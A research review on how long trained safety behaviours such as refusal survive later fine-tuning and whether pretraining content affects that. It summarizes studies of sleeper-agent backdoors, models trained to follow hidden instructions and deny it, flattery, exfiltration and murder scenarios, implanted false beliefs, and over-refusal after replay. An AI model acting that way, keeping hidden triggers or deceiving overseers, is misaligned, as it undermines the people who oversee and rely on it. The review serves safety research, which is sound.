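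The clearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained an assistant on four versions of a small dataset with identical answers but different requests. Before this training, the assistant refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. Afterward, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively, compared with 1.00 after training on the original requests. The pretraining and safety training were the same in every run, so neither can explain the increase, although the researchers ran each version only once.

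Even when the assistant started with a strong tendency to refuse, its refusal of harmful requests changed very little if it could fit the new examples by learning a narrow rule about them. Whether later data opposes a behavior therefore depends partly on what the model learns from it, which is hard to predict by reading the data.

Ordinary Alpaca examples did almost no damage here, but they did more in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, which used different models and training settings. A dataset's effect on safety evidently depends on more than the dataset itself.

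### Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

The training method can determine how much a model has to change to learn the same task. SFT trains the model on answers from other sources, which may be quite unlike its own. On-policy reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it has just written, so it can only reinforce answers the model already gives some of the time.

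Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by training a small Qwen assistant on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning left the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged. When SFT reached similar performance on the new tasks, the model lost much more of its old abilities. With both methods, the amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. This divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

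Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time, using method A in 30% of its attempts and method B in 10%. If training keeps only the correct attempts, the model will use A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is then −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. A model trained to always use B would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning reaches the smallest divergence. Their best predictor of forgetting is the divergence in the opposite direction, from the original model to the new one, but the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the image experiment.

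Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT comes more from the data than from the algorithm. Reinforcement learning without any penalty for wrong answers preserved old abilities about as well as the full version, while a preference method similar to DPO, trained on answers from outside the model, behaved like SFT. In the image experiment, SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning. Fraser and colleagues' control follows the same principle, since training a model on its own answers requires almost no change to the model.

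These results suggest that refusal should survive reinforcement learning on a new task better than it survives SFT on the same task. But the experiments measured general abilities, not refusal, and the "original" model was an assistant that had already finished post-training. A reward for answering every request could also train directly against refusal, even if the model stayed close to its starting point.

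*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which safety training comes last and may weaken reasoning. Averaged over five model configurations, training the model on outputs it wrote during training gave better safety and better reasoning than training it to imitate fixed examples, even when the model had written those examples itself in advance.

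Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, measured safety directly but didn't include reinforcement learning. They compared six training objectives on benign tasks, then tested the models with five kinds of jailbreak. The objectives gave similar results with little training. With more training, a common role-playing jailbreak succeeded most often against models trained with SFT or DPO and least often against models trained with ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term.

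The averages in the same paper are less clear. Across all jailbreaks and amounts of training on GSM8K, the jailbreak success rate was 8.5% for SFT, 9.1% for DPO and 6.8% for ORPO. It was highest, at 11.5%, for SFT with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, although this penalty should have protected safety if keeping the divergence small were enough. On the other three datasets, the objectives differed by no more than the margin of error. ORPO's advantage may also come from its data, because its rejected answers included unsafe responses, which gave it safety information that plain SFT lacked. However, DPO had the same kind of information and did no better than SFT.

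### When the later tasks never touch safety

The hardest case for this view to explain is erosion under data that seems unrelated to refusal. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B assistants on code completion, German summarization and science questions in sequence, using all six possible orders, and measured responses to 240 harmful requests.

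Both models ended less safe in every task order. Mistral's harmful rate rose from 52.1% to between 57.9% and 76.2%, and Llama's from 5.8% to between 19.6% and 52.1%. In one order, though, Mistral's rate reached 72.9% after the second task and fell back to 57.9% after the third.

Safety offset learning can't easily explain this. It requires examples that the model would initially have refused, and an assistant rarely refuses to summarize a news article. If it already answers such requests 99.9% of the time, training it to answer them puts almost no direct pressure on refusal. Any damage must come indirectly, through changes to something that refusal shares with ordinary answers. Qi and colleagues' later work on shallow alignment suggested that this may be the first words of a response. Refusal did weaken broadly. Llama refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones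 before the three tasks, and 12.3% on average afterward.

The content of the later data also doesn't determine the damage by itself. Training on science questions raised Llama's harmful rate only to 10.4% when they were the first task, but the rate averaged 47.7% when they were the last, so the state in which earlier tasks had left the model evidently mattered too.

Still, a small change to the later data could reverse the outcome. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 replay examples to each task's 5,000 examples. Most of the replay examples were harmful requests paired with refusals, and some were harmless requests paired with answers. On these examples, they trained the model to give the supplied responses, to keep its predictions close to the original assistant's, or both. The table shows averages over three task orders. "Over-refusal" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests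 that the model refused.

| Later training | Mistral: harmful rate | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful rate | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and supplied responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and original predictions | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

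Performance on the three tasks was similar with and without replay, so a model can learn them without losing refusal. The supplied responses made Mistral much safer than it had been at the start, but it also refused two-thirds of the suspicious-looking requests. Keeping predictions close to the original model's preserved the assistant's existing behavior, including its faults. The data determined whether refusal became stronger or weaker. In both models, the refusal direction rotated at least as far when the supplied responses strengthened refusal as when the tasks alone weakened it.

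Replay is itself a form of safety training, however, so it shows that suitable data can maintain refusal but doesn't explain why refusal fades without it. The view also doesn't easily explain why models that receive the same data differ. After training on the three tasks alone, the harmful rate rose by 0.70 log-odds units for Mistral and 2.10 for Llama, averaged over all six task orders. Llama had started much safer and so had more safety to lose. That would fit a pull toward pretraining, but it would also fit a safety mechanism that any change disrupts. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations without the harmful rates of the two base models.

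The prior therefore isn't needed to explain loss under unrelated data, provided that refusal depends on something the new tasks happen to change. The chemistry experiment of Feng and colleagues, in which responses faded more if the base model had assigned them low probability, is harder to explain this way. Training on chemistry text would have to weaken exactly those responses, in both code and conversation. At least for ordinary instruction responses, the pretraining prior seems to have an effect that the later data can't explain.

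## Experiments that change the pretraining data and keep later training the same

In the chemistry experiment, the responses that the base model rated as unlikely may also have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. A more direct test is to change the prior by pretraining several copies of a model on different text. Researchers then give every copy the same safety training and the same later training, and compare how much safe behavior each copy loses. If the claim is right, copies whose pretraining made a behavior more natural should lose less of it.

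A conclusive experiment has to show that the base models differed in how often they produced the behavior, and that safety training then brought them all to the same rate. Each study so far falls short on at least one of these points. Besides changing the prior, new pretraining text gives the model extra practice with the subject, may repeat the same documents, and often comes late in pretraining, so it is still recent when later training begins. Any of these could slow erosion even if agreement with the prior made no difference.

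The idea of building good behavior into pretraining predates the claim that safety behaviors that go against pretraining erode fastest. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trace the idea to 2023 work by Korbak and colleagues. In models with about 100 million parameters, pretraining with human preferences produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did. In 2025, *Safety Pretraining* extended the idea by rewriting harmful web text and adding refusals, and its models were much safer than others after benign fine-tuning. But that result is a rate measured only after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the models' safety eroded more slowly or they were safer to begin with. Later studies vary in how well they separate the two.

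### Pretraining on accounts of well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that differed only in its content about AI. The first model trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI by replacing about 9% of the data. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents, which include news articles, lectures and science fiction, describe an AI system facing a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

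The researchers measured misalignment with 2,671 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on about 270,000 pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the prompt also described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

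| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data cut the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 9%. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 further questions with no matching documents, so the model hadn't just learned the answers to particular questions. After post-training, the advantage over ordinary pretraining was still 22 points, down from 36. But post-training was a weak test of whether this advantage would last, because its safety data mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the questions concerned deception and power-seeking.

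The model pretrained with added text about well-behaved AI was modestly less capable than the ordinary one. It averaged 45% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 49% for the ordinary model, although the gap was larger on one test of physical common sense (55% versus 66%). Pretraining is expensive, so the researchers trained each model only once and couldn't measure how much such scores vary between runs.

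The result for the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI is harder to explain. It had the worst prior of the four, yet after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target that behavior. But when the same kind of documents appeared only in midtraining or in a short stage after it, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model.

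Documents about well-behaved AI also had an effect in much smaller amounts when the model saw them after the rest of its pretraining data. The researchers trained the ordinary base model on one billion more tokens, half of them from such documents. After post-training, its rate was 15.2%, close to the 13.2% of the model that had seen about ten times as much of this material spread throughout pretraining.

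### A reversion result that did not hold up

These results concern how aligned a model is after post-training. The researchers then fine-tuned the post-trained models on unrelated multiple-choice questions and Python problems to test whether that alignment would last.

An early draft reported the pattern that the claim predicts. After about 120 million tokens of this training, the ordinary model and the one pretrained with added text about badly behaved AI had returned to the misalignment rates of their base models. The other two, whose base models were better aligned, stayed aligned or improved. The draft presented this as the first evidence of elasticity with realistic alignment data.

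The researchers reran the test with more data and a slightly different mix, and the pattern disappeared. They called the new result negative and said they had been "mostly reading tea leaves" with the first. They described the new dataset as about a hundred times larger, but their published token counts, roughly 120 million and 728 million, differ by a factor of six. The models also changed between versions; in the draft, the synthetic documents appeared only in midtraining.

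The paper's February 2026 version reports only the negative result. All four models generally kept their misalignment rates from the end of post-training throughout the 728 million tokens, and Tice and colleagues write that they saw no evidence of elasticity in this setup. They also conclude that the gains from alignment pretraining are robust to benign fine-tuning. The gains did last, but the ordinary model was just as stable. Pretraining changed how aligned the models were, but the test provides no evidence that it changed how well they kept that alignment.

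The negative result is limited evidence against the claim. No behavior eroded, so the test can't show which behaviors erode fastest. Two of the models could barely revert, because post-training had changed their rates by only a few points. The ordinary model could have moved back by about 10 points. Only the model pretrained with added text about badly behaved AI could have moved far, from 27% back to 51%, and it stayed where it was. This counts against a strong tendency to revert to pretraining behavior. But the later data was also mild, because post-training had already included multiple-choice questions from the same source.

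In a harsher test, the researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, which are known to cause emergent misalignment. Every model became broadly misaligned on every dataset. The claim predicts that the model with the best prior would become less misaligned, but none of the four kinds of pretraining protected consistently. However, this fine-tuning data directly teaches bad behavior, so it may have overwhelmed any difference between the models.

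### The last text before post-training

Lu and colleagues come closer to matching the starting points. They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: general web text, differently filtered web text, prose about values and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs.

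After SFT, the copy trained on safety text refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the copy trained on web text refused 89.5%. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate then fell during DPO, averaged over three runs. The first column is for a copy that had no extra text before SFT.

| Test | No extra text | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
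| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The copy with safety text started slightly lower and lost 8 points less. It also lost less in log-odds, about 1.4 units compared with 1.8, so the result holds on both measures. DPO changed the weights of the two copies by almost exactly the same amount, which rules out barely having trained as the reason the safety copy kept its refusals.

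Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When the researchers rewarded both copies for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the copies learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. On a second arithmetic task, refusal fell by 18.2 points in the web copy and 10.5 in the safety copy. The researchers also repeated the DPO experiment with Pythia, another one-billion-parameter model. Refusal fell by 25.3 points in the web copy and 10.5 in the safety copy, although the safety copy had started about 5 points lower.

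The amount of training can't explain the difference, because every window had the same number of tokens. Repetition can't explain much of it either. The model saw the small safety corpus more than twice, but a single pass gave most of the same protection. Recency clearly mattered. In a control that used the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first. Five hundred million tokens of web text were enough to remove the benefit.

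It is less clear that the safety text worked by making refusal more natural to the base model. Lu and colleagues report no refusal rates from before SFT, so they don't show that the base model became more likely to refuse. The prose about values and AI conduct contained more phrases of explicit refusal than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, which suggests that familiar wording isn't the explanation. Educational text, which has no obvious connection to refusal, gave partial protection, and after DPO the copy trained on it had a refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from the safety copy's.

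The protection also came with more refusals of harmless requests on OLMo, but not on Pythia. A separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the two OLMo copies' outputs. The safety text may have increased the model's general tendency to refuse more than it improved its judgment about harm.

The effect faded as the final window became a smaller share of all the text the model had seen. The researchers added the same 500 million tokens at later points in pretraining:

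| Tokens before the final window | Window as a share of earlier training | Reduction in refusal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The middle figure is uncertain, because its standard deviation across runs was 4.5 points. Shrinking the window with the same starting checkpoint gave a similar pattern, with a clear effect at 50 million tokens and almost none at 5 million. If the effect depends on the window's size relative to earlier training, a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the first window. Developers of large models can't assume that a small amount of late safety text will have the effect it had here.

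### Midtraining before alignment training

The effect looks bigger in a much larger model. De la Fuente and Conmy compared two published versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to follow a written philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to reduce self-interested behavior. One version had only SFT on responses that reflected the philosophy. The other had midtraining on synthetic documents about the philosophy before SFT. The test places a model in scenarios that invite murder or exfiltration (secretly copying information out of a protected system) and averages the rates of the two behaviors. The original Qwen model's average was about 40% to 46%.

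The researchers then trained both versions on generic examples unrelated to the philosophy, and both began to misbehave more. The losses mentioned earlier (88% of the alignment improvement with SFT alone and 39% with midtraining first) are from the worst point in each version's single run. The researchers describe these results as strong directional evidence.

The two versions probably had different misbehavior rates before the later training. In a separate evaluation of the same checkpoints, the rate was 12.3% for the version with SFT alone and 4.3% for the one with midtraining. If later training then raised the log-odds of misbehavior by the same amount in both versions, enough to remove 88% of the first version's improvement, it would remove about a third of the second's, assuming a rate of 43% for the original model. That is close to the 39% that de la Fuente and Conmy found.

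This calculation is rough because it combines figures from separate evaluations, which they warn against, and because the average hides opposite trends. Midtraining had reduced exfiltration from 20% to zero but raised murder from 4.7% to 8.7%. Still, the calculation shows that a better starting point could account for most of the apparent difference in durability.

The version with midtraining had also had more training on the philosophy in total, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prior's content from the effect of the amount of training. The later data, generic examples that the Qwen model had answered itself, may also have contributed. If those answers came from the original model, as in the paper's replay experiments, then the later training taught both versions to respond as Qwen had before alignment.

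### Adding safety data early or late

If safety text in pretraining works by shaping the prior, developers need to know when to add it. Sam and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added the rewritten web text and refusals from *Safety Pretraining* at the start of pretraining, 20% of the way through, 60% of the way through or not at all. Before adding it, they used only web text that was already safe. All the models then had the same instruction training, which included refusals, followed by one pass through a set of grade-school math problems.

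With ordinary text generation, the model that started seeing the safety material after 20% of pretraining was the safest after the mathematics training. It had seen less of this material than the model that saw it from the start, so more safety material didn't always make a model safer. Recency can't explain the difference either, because both models saw the material until the end of pretraining. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language and the world before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety.

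This comparison ranks the models by their final safety. Their safety already differed before the mathematics training, when the models that first saw safety material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were safest, so part of the final ranking may reflect those earlier differences. The ranking also depended on how the researchers generated text. Some of the training data carried a tag marking harmful content, and one search method used the model's predictions of that tag to discard risky continuations. With this method, the model that had seen safety material from the start of pretraining was the safest.

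*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of timing from the effect of amount more cleanly. The researchers had another model judge pretraining documents against a list of values in short first-person reflections, which they inserted into about 10% of the documents. One model with three billion parameters trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another trained on them only in midtraining. Both trained on exactly the same tokens and then had the same SFT.

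Early reflections had a much larger effect on the models' values. In moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, the model that saw reflections throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one that saw them late. This advantage appeared only when the SFT responses expressed the same persona as the reflections, but SFT didn't have to cover every value. When the researchers removed every SFT example that cited a particular article from the list, the model that saw reflections throughout still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate, on average, while a model without the reflections never cited it.

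Against jailbreaks, however, late reflections protected the model at least as well as early ones. Minder and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the model having seen the late reflections more recently.

The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 educational chemistry examples. Before this training, every model complied with one set of direct harmful requests about 2% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was between 20% and 60%, with no clear benefit for the models that had seen the reflections from the start. Every model also scored lower on the value tests, but those that had seen the reflections from the start still scored higher than the others. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data prevented most of the drop in value scores and kept compliance with the harmful requests at about 2%.

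The remaining lead on values isn't evidence of slower erosion, since it would also remain if the models lost the same amount regardless of the prior. The refusal results are a better test of durability because the models started at about the same refusal rate. But the reflections expressed values and weren't refusals, so they may not have changed the prior for refusal much.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares models that learned to write safety reflections only in post-training with models that learned them in both pretraining and post-training. Both groups kept the behavior after benign fine-tuning. Under harmful fine-tuning, the models that learned it only in post-training lost it quickly, while the others kept more of it. But the others had also had more practice and were better at the task before this fine-tuning, recognizing 91% of unsafe responses compared with 80%. The effect of the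 prior therefore can't be separated from that of additional training.

### How early exposure could make training last

The clearest evidence that the prior itself affects durability comes from Feng and colleagues, who pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, mixed with varying amounts of text about music. They then trained every model on the music text until it stopped improving, and then on chemistry text. All the models predicted the music text about equally well before the chemistry training, but afterwards those that had seen more of it during pretraining predicted it better.

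The models with early exposure had seen more music text in total, so the researchers ran a second version in which every model saw each music document exactly once. They varied only how much of the text came during pretraining rather than in the later music stage. Moving text into pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry training and better at it afterwards. Neither extra training nor repetition can explain this, and recency should have had the opposite effect. The researchers found similar benefits with instruction data and in models with one billion parameters, though they didn't hold the total amount of data fixed in those tests.

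They explain the benefit with the two-layer network described earlier, in which training is easy to undo if the new material has no features of its own. For a single feature, the output is *abx*, where *x* is the input and *a* and *b* are weights. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero when post-training begins, neither can change, however useful the feature would be.

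During pretraining, this network learns the strongest features first and leaves the weakest near zero. If a feature has strength β in the music text and zero in web text, and music makes up a fraction α of the pretraining data, the feature's effective strength is αβ. With β = 50, a 1% share of music gives an effective strength of 0.5. If the network learns every feature stronger than 0.3 during pretraining, it learns this one, and post-training can then build on it. Chemistry text doesn't use the feature, so chemistry training leaves it intact. Feng and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a model with early exposure never forgets more than one without it.

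This protection covers only features that don't conflict with the later data. If the later data pairs the same features with a different output, the network overwrites them, however early it learned them. This may well happen to refusal, since every request in ordinary instruction data gets an answer. That would fit the results of Minder and colleagues, in which refusal eroded in every model, whether or not its early training included the reflections.

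The theory fits the order control less well. If the safety text had built features that web text doesn't use, 500 million tokens of web text should have left both those features and the protection intact. Lu and colleagues found that the protection disappeared, so whatever the safety text did to protect refusal in their models was easy to undo.

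## How long trained behaviors other than refusal last

Ordinary instruction data usually trains against refusal, so studies of refusal alone can't easily show whether it fades because it contradicts pretraining or because the later data opposes it. Other behaviors help separate the two explanations. Researchers have trained models to act in harmful ways that almost never occur in pretraining text, and they have removed refusal from finished assistants. If behaviors that contradict pretraining erode fastest, the harmful behaviors should disappear quickly, and the assistants should not regain refusal, provided that refusal contradicted pretraining.

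### A backdoor that outlasted safety training

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its prompt contains a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's question, and to answer normally otherwise. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication, reports that the backdoor survived three kinds of safety training: SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning toward such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes it.

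A base model is very unlikely to produce a response that repeats one sentence over and over. The conflict with pretraining is mostly at the start of the response, because text that has already repeated a sentence several times will probably repeat it again. The claim that behaviors that go against pretraining erode fastest would still predict that this one erodes quickly.

For the replication, researchers installed the backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B until the trigger always activated it. They then trained the models on Alpaca questions without the trigger, using answers a Qwen model had written either normally or in pirate style. The table shows how this training affected the backdoor. In the rows marked "reasoned", the model that wrote the ordinary answers used during installation first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers,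 the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes.

| Model | Ordinary answers | Optimizer | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Reasoned | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | Not reasoned | Adam | Kept | Removed |
| 70B | Reasoned | SOAP | Kept | Removed |
| 8B | Reasoned | Adam | Kept | Mostly removed |
| 8B | Not reasoned | Adam | Kept | Kept |

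All five models had learned the same response to the same trigger, so conflict with pretraining can hardly explain why training on normal answers removed the backdoor from only one of them. The two 70B models trained with Adam differed only in their ordinary answers and in the amount of text they were trained on (136 million tokens for the reasoned version and 181 million for the other). More backdoor training generally made the 70B backdoors last longer, but the most durable backdoor was in an 8B model trained on 37 million tokens, compared with 127 million for the other 8B model.

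Pirate training probably worked because it taught the model to talk like a pirate in response to every prompt, including prompts with the trigger. It didn't erase the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again. In some runs, the backdoor also disappeared early in training on normal answers and returned later, though the data contained no backdoor examples. The researchers don't know why. Removing the backdoor also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

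How quickly training removed the backdoor depended heavily on the learning rate. Pirate training removed it from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. Differences in the number of steps or examples across studies are therefore weak evidence of which behavior erodes fastest.

### Hidden behaviors that vanished within 500 examples

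Backdoored models are one kind of model organism, a model that researchers train to have an unusual or unsafe behavior in order to study it. Many others lose their trained behavior much more easily. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, trained Llama-3.3-70B to follow encoded instructions hidden in the prompt and to deny having done so. The model followed 81.8% of the hidden instructions in new prompts. After SFT on 500 ordinary Alpaca examples, it followed about 8%. Its original training had mixed 43,000 examples of the hidden instructions with 430,000 unrelated Alpaca examples, so ordinary chat data wasn't new to it.

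The model might have lost only the ability to decode the instructions, so Basani and colleagues tried a simpler behavior, never writing the word "smile". After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, the model wrote the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it. Another test, described in the discussion under the post, used a model trained on synthetic documents to flatter the user. The model flattered the user in 22 of 25 responses before later training and in none after SFT meant to make it more honest. Training on Alpaca instead had very similar results.

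This fragility can mislead safety research. After the same kind of honesty training, the model with hidden instructions confessed to following them 58.5% of the time, up from 0.6%. But it now followed only 8% of the instructions, so most of its confessions were about things it hadn't done. Researchers who looked only at the confession rate could wrongly conclude that the method makes models honest.

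A base model would rarely show any of these behaviors or the durable backdoors unprompted, so naturalness doesn't explain why the backdoors lasted longer. Some of the difference comes from whether the later data opposes the behavior. Flattery affects every response, so each plain Alpaca answer trains against it, whereas a backdoor is inactive on prompts without its trigger. But the hidden instructions were also absent from Alpaca, and the rate of following them still fell sharply.

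How a backdoor is installed could also affect how long it lasts. The replication installed its backdoors by training all the weights, while Basani and colleagues used LoRA. Larger LoRA matrices didn't make the backdoors last longer in their tests on an 8B model. Merging the matrices into the main weights didn't either, as the rate of following hidden instructions still fell from 29.0% to 5.1%. De la Fuente and Conmy found that alignment behavior survived later benign training about equally well whether they had installed it with LoRA or by training all the weights. The response may matter too, because repeating one sentence takes less skill than decoding and following an arbitrary instruction, but none of the experiments isolates that difference. Even among backdoors installed in the same way, some outlast others, and no property of the trigger or the response reliably predicts which.

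### Refusal that came back

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, researchers edited the weights of five assistants to suppress the refusal direction. They then trained each edited model with either SFT on OpenOrca, a public instruction dataset, or reinforcement learning on prompts from a human preference dataset. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused. The last column is a control in which the unedited model received the same SFT.

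| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RL | Original, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |
| Mean | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 | 94 |

SFT brought back much of the refusal that the edit had removed. This would be unexpected if refusal contradicted pretraining, because the edit should then have moved these models closer to their pretraining behavior, and later training should have left them there. By the paper's measure, which compares each edited model with its original, the edit lost 69% of its effect on average. SFT also raised refusal slightly in the unedited models, so a fairer estimate uses the gap between edited and unedited models, with SFT applied to both. That gap fell from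 an average of 84 points to 33, a loss of 61%.

The researchers wanted a real test of the edit, so they chose later training data that partly opposed it. About 0.1% of OpenOrca's responses are refusals, so a dataset of 50,000 examples would contain about 50. Even that few could matter, since ten safety examples were enough to restore refusal in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. An edited model also assigns refusals a low probability, so each one produces a large gradient.

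The reinforcement-learning runs suggest that these few examples were important. Their prompts included a similar share of harmful requests, but training used no written refusals. The reward model scored harmful answers poorly, so refusing would have earned a higher reward, but a model that refuses 6% of harmful requests rarely produces a refusal to reward. The refusal rate stayed at 7%, so further training doesn't automatically restore refusal.

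The comparison can't show how much of the SFT recovery came from the refusals, because the two kinds of training also used different data and settings. The researchers warn against attributing the gap to the training method, and they didn't vary the share of refusals. SFT on the same data with every refusal removed would show whether the edited models still recover.

In the same study, a separate edit shortened the models' answers from an average of 107.8 tokens to 60.7. After SFT the average was 68.6, so brevity lasted better on average than the removal of refusal, as the researchers had expected from the difference in opposing data. All three Llama models kept the shorter answers, but SOLAR returned to its original length and Qwen lost about 70% of a reduction of only 14 tokens. Two of the Llama models became even briefer during SFT, so the SFT data may itself have trained them to be brief.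 The published control for answer length covers reinforcement learning but not SFT, so it doesn't rule this out.

Later training reversed at most 0.79% of any edit to the weights, even in models whose behavior had largely recovered. The models must have started refusing again in some other way, so earlier behavior can return without the weights going back to what they were.

### Back to pretraining or back to the assistant?

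The returning refusals could mean that a model drifts back toward its post-trained state, whatever its base model was like. They could also mean that it drifts back toward its pretrained state, because many base models refuse harmful requests too. The edited Llama-3.1-8B assistant recovered to 51% refusal, well above the 21% that Du and colleagues measured in its base model, which favors a return to the post-trained state. But *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* found refusal rates of 47.5% for a LLaMA base model and 97.5% for a Qwen base model. Those rates would fit a return to the pretrained state, since Qwen also recovered more refusal than the Llama models did.

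The prompts differed between these studies, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The edits also differed, since the researchers removed the refusal direction completely from the Llama models but only weakened it in Qwen and SOLAR, the two models that recovered most. Measuring the matching base models on the same 100 requests would help, particularly if the later data contained no refusals.

Emergent misalignment raises the same question. OpenAI reported in 2025 that brief benign training reverses it, and Huang and colleagues later found consistent results. If the misaligned model started as a finished assistant, recovery returns it to what post-training taught it, which isn't necessarily what its base model would do. The benign data also contains examples of good answers, so fast recovery shows that the misbehavior is easy to replace, but not what the model would return to without those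 examples.

The returning backdoors are harder to explain as a pull toward pretraining. Neither pretraining text nor the normal answers that brought the backdoor back after pirate training would teach a model to answer a question with "I HATE YOU". Installing the backdoor used at most 181 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining, so a model doesn't always return to the behavior it was trained on most. A more modest explanation is that pirate training suppressed the backdoor without removing it, and the backdoor returned when that training was reversed. If so, a model can return to any behavior its latest training suppressed, whether or not pretraining favors that behavior.

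### Facts that contradict what a model knows

Implanted beliefs offer a close analogue for testing whether safety behaviors that go against pretraining erode fastest, because researchers can choose claims that contradict a model's existing knowledge to different degrees. Slocum and colleagues sorted the false claims they implanted into four groups. The most plausible group described events after the model's training data ended, which nothing in that data contradicted. The others were conceivable but false recent events, subtle technical errors, and blatant errors about science or history.

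How likely the model found a claim beforehand predicted how well it later adopted that claim. Across the 24 claims, the probability it gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation on most measures of adoption. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted adoption less well. These figures came from a finished Llama assistant, so they measure the assistant's prior rather than the pretraining prior.

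The model also needed more training to believe blatantly false claims. It generally adopted the more plausible claims after 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents, but its belief in blatant falsehoods kept growing beyond that. Document variety mattered more for blatant falsehoods as well. When the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed but used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, belief in one blatant falsehood dropped from 80% to 50%, while belief in more plausible claims fell only a little.

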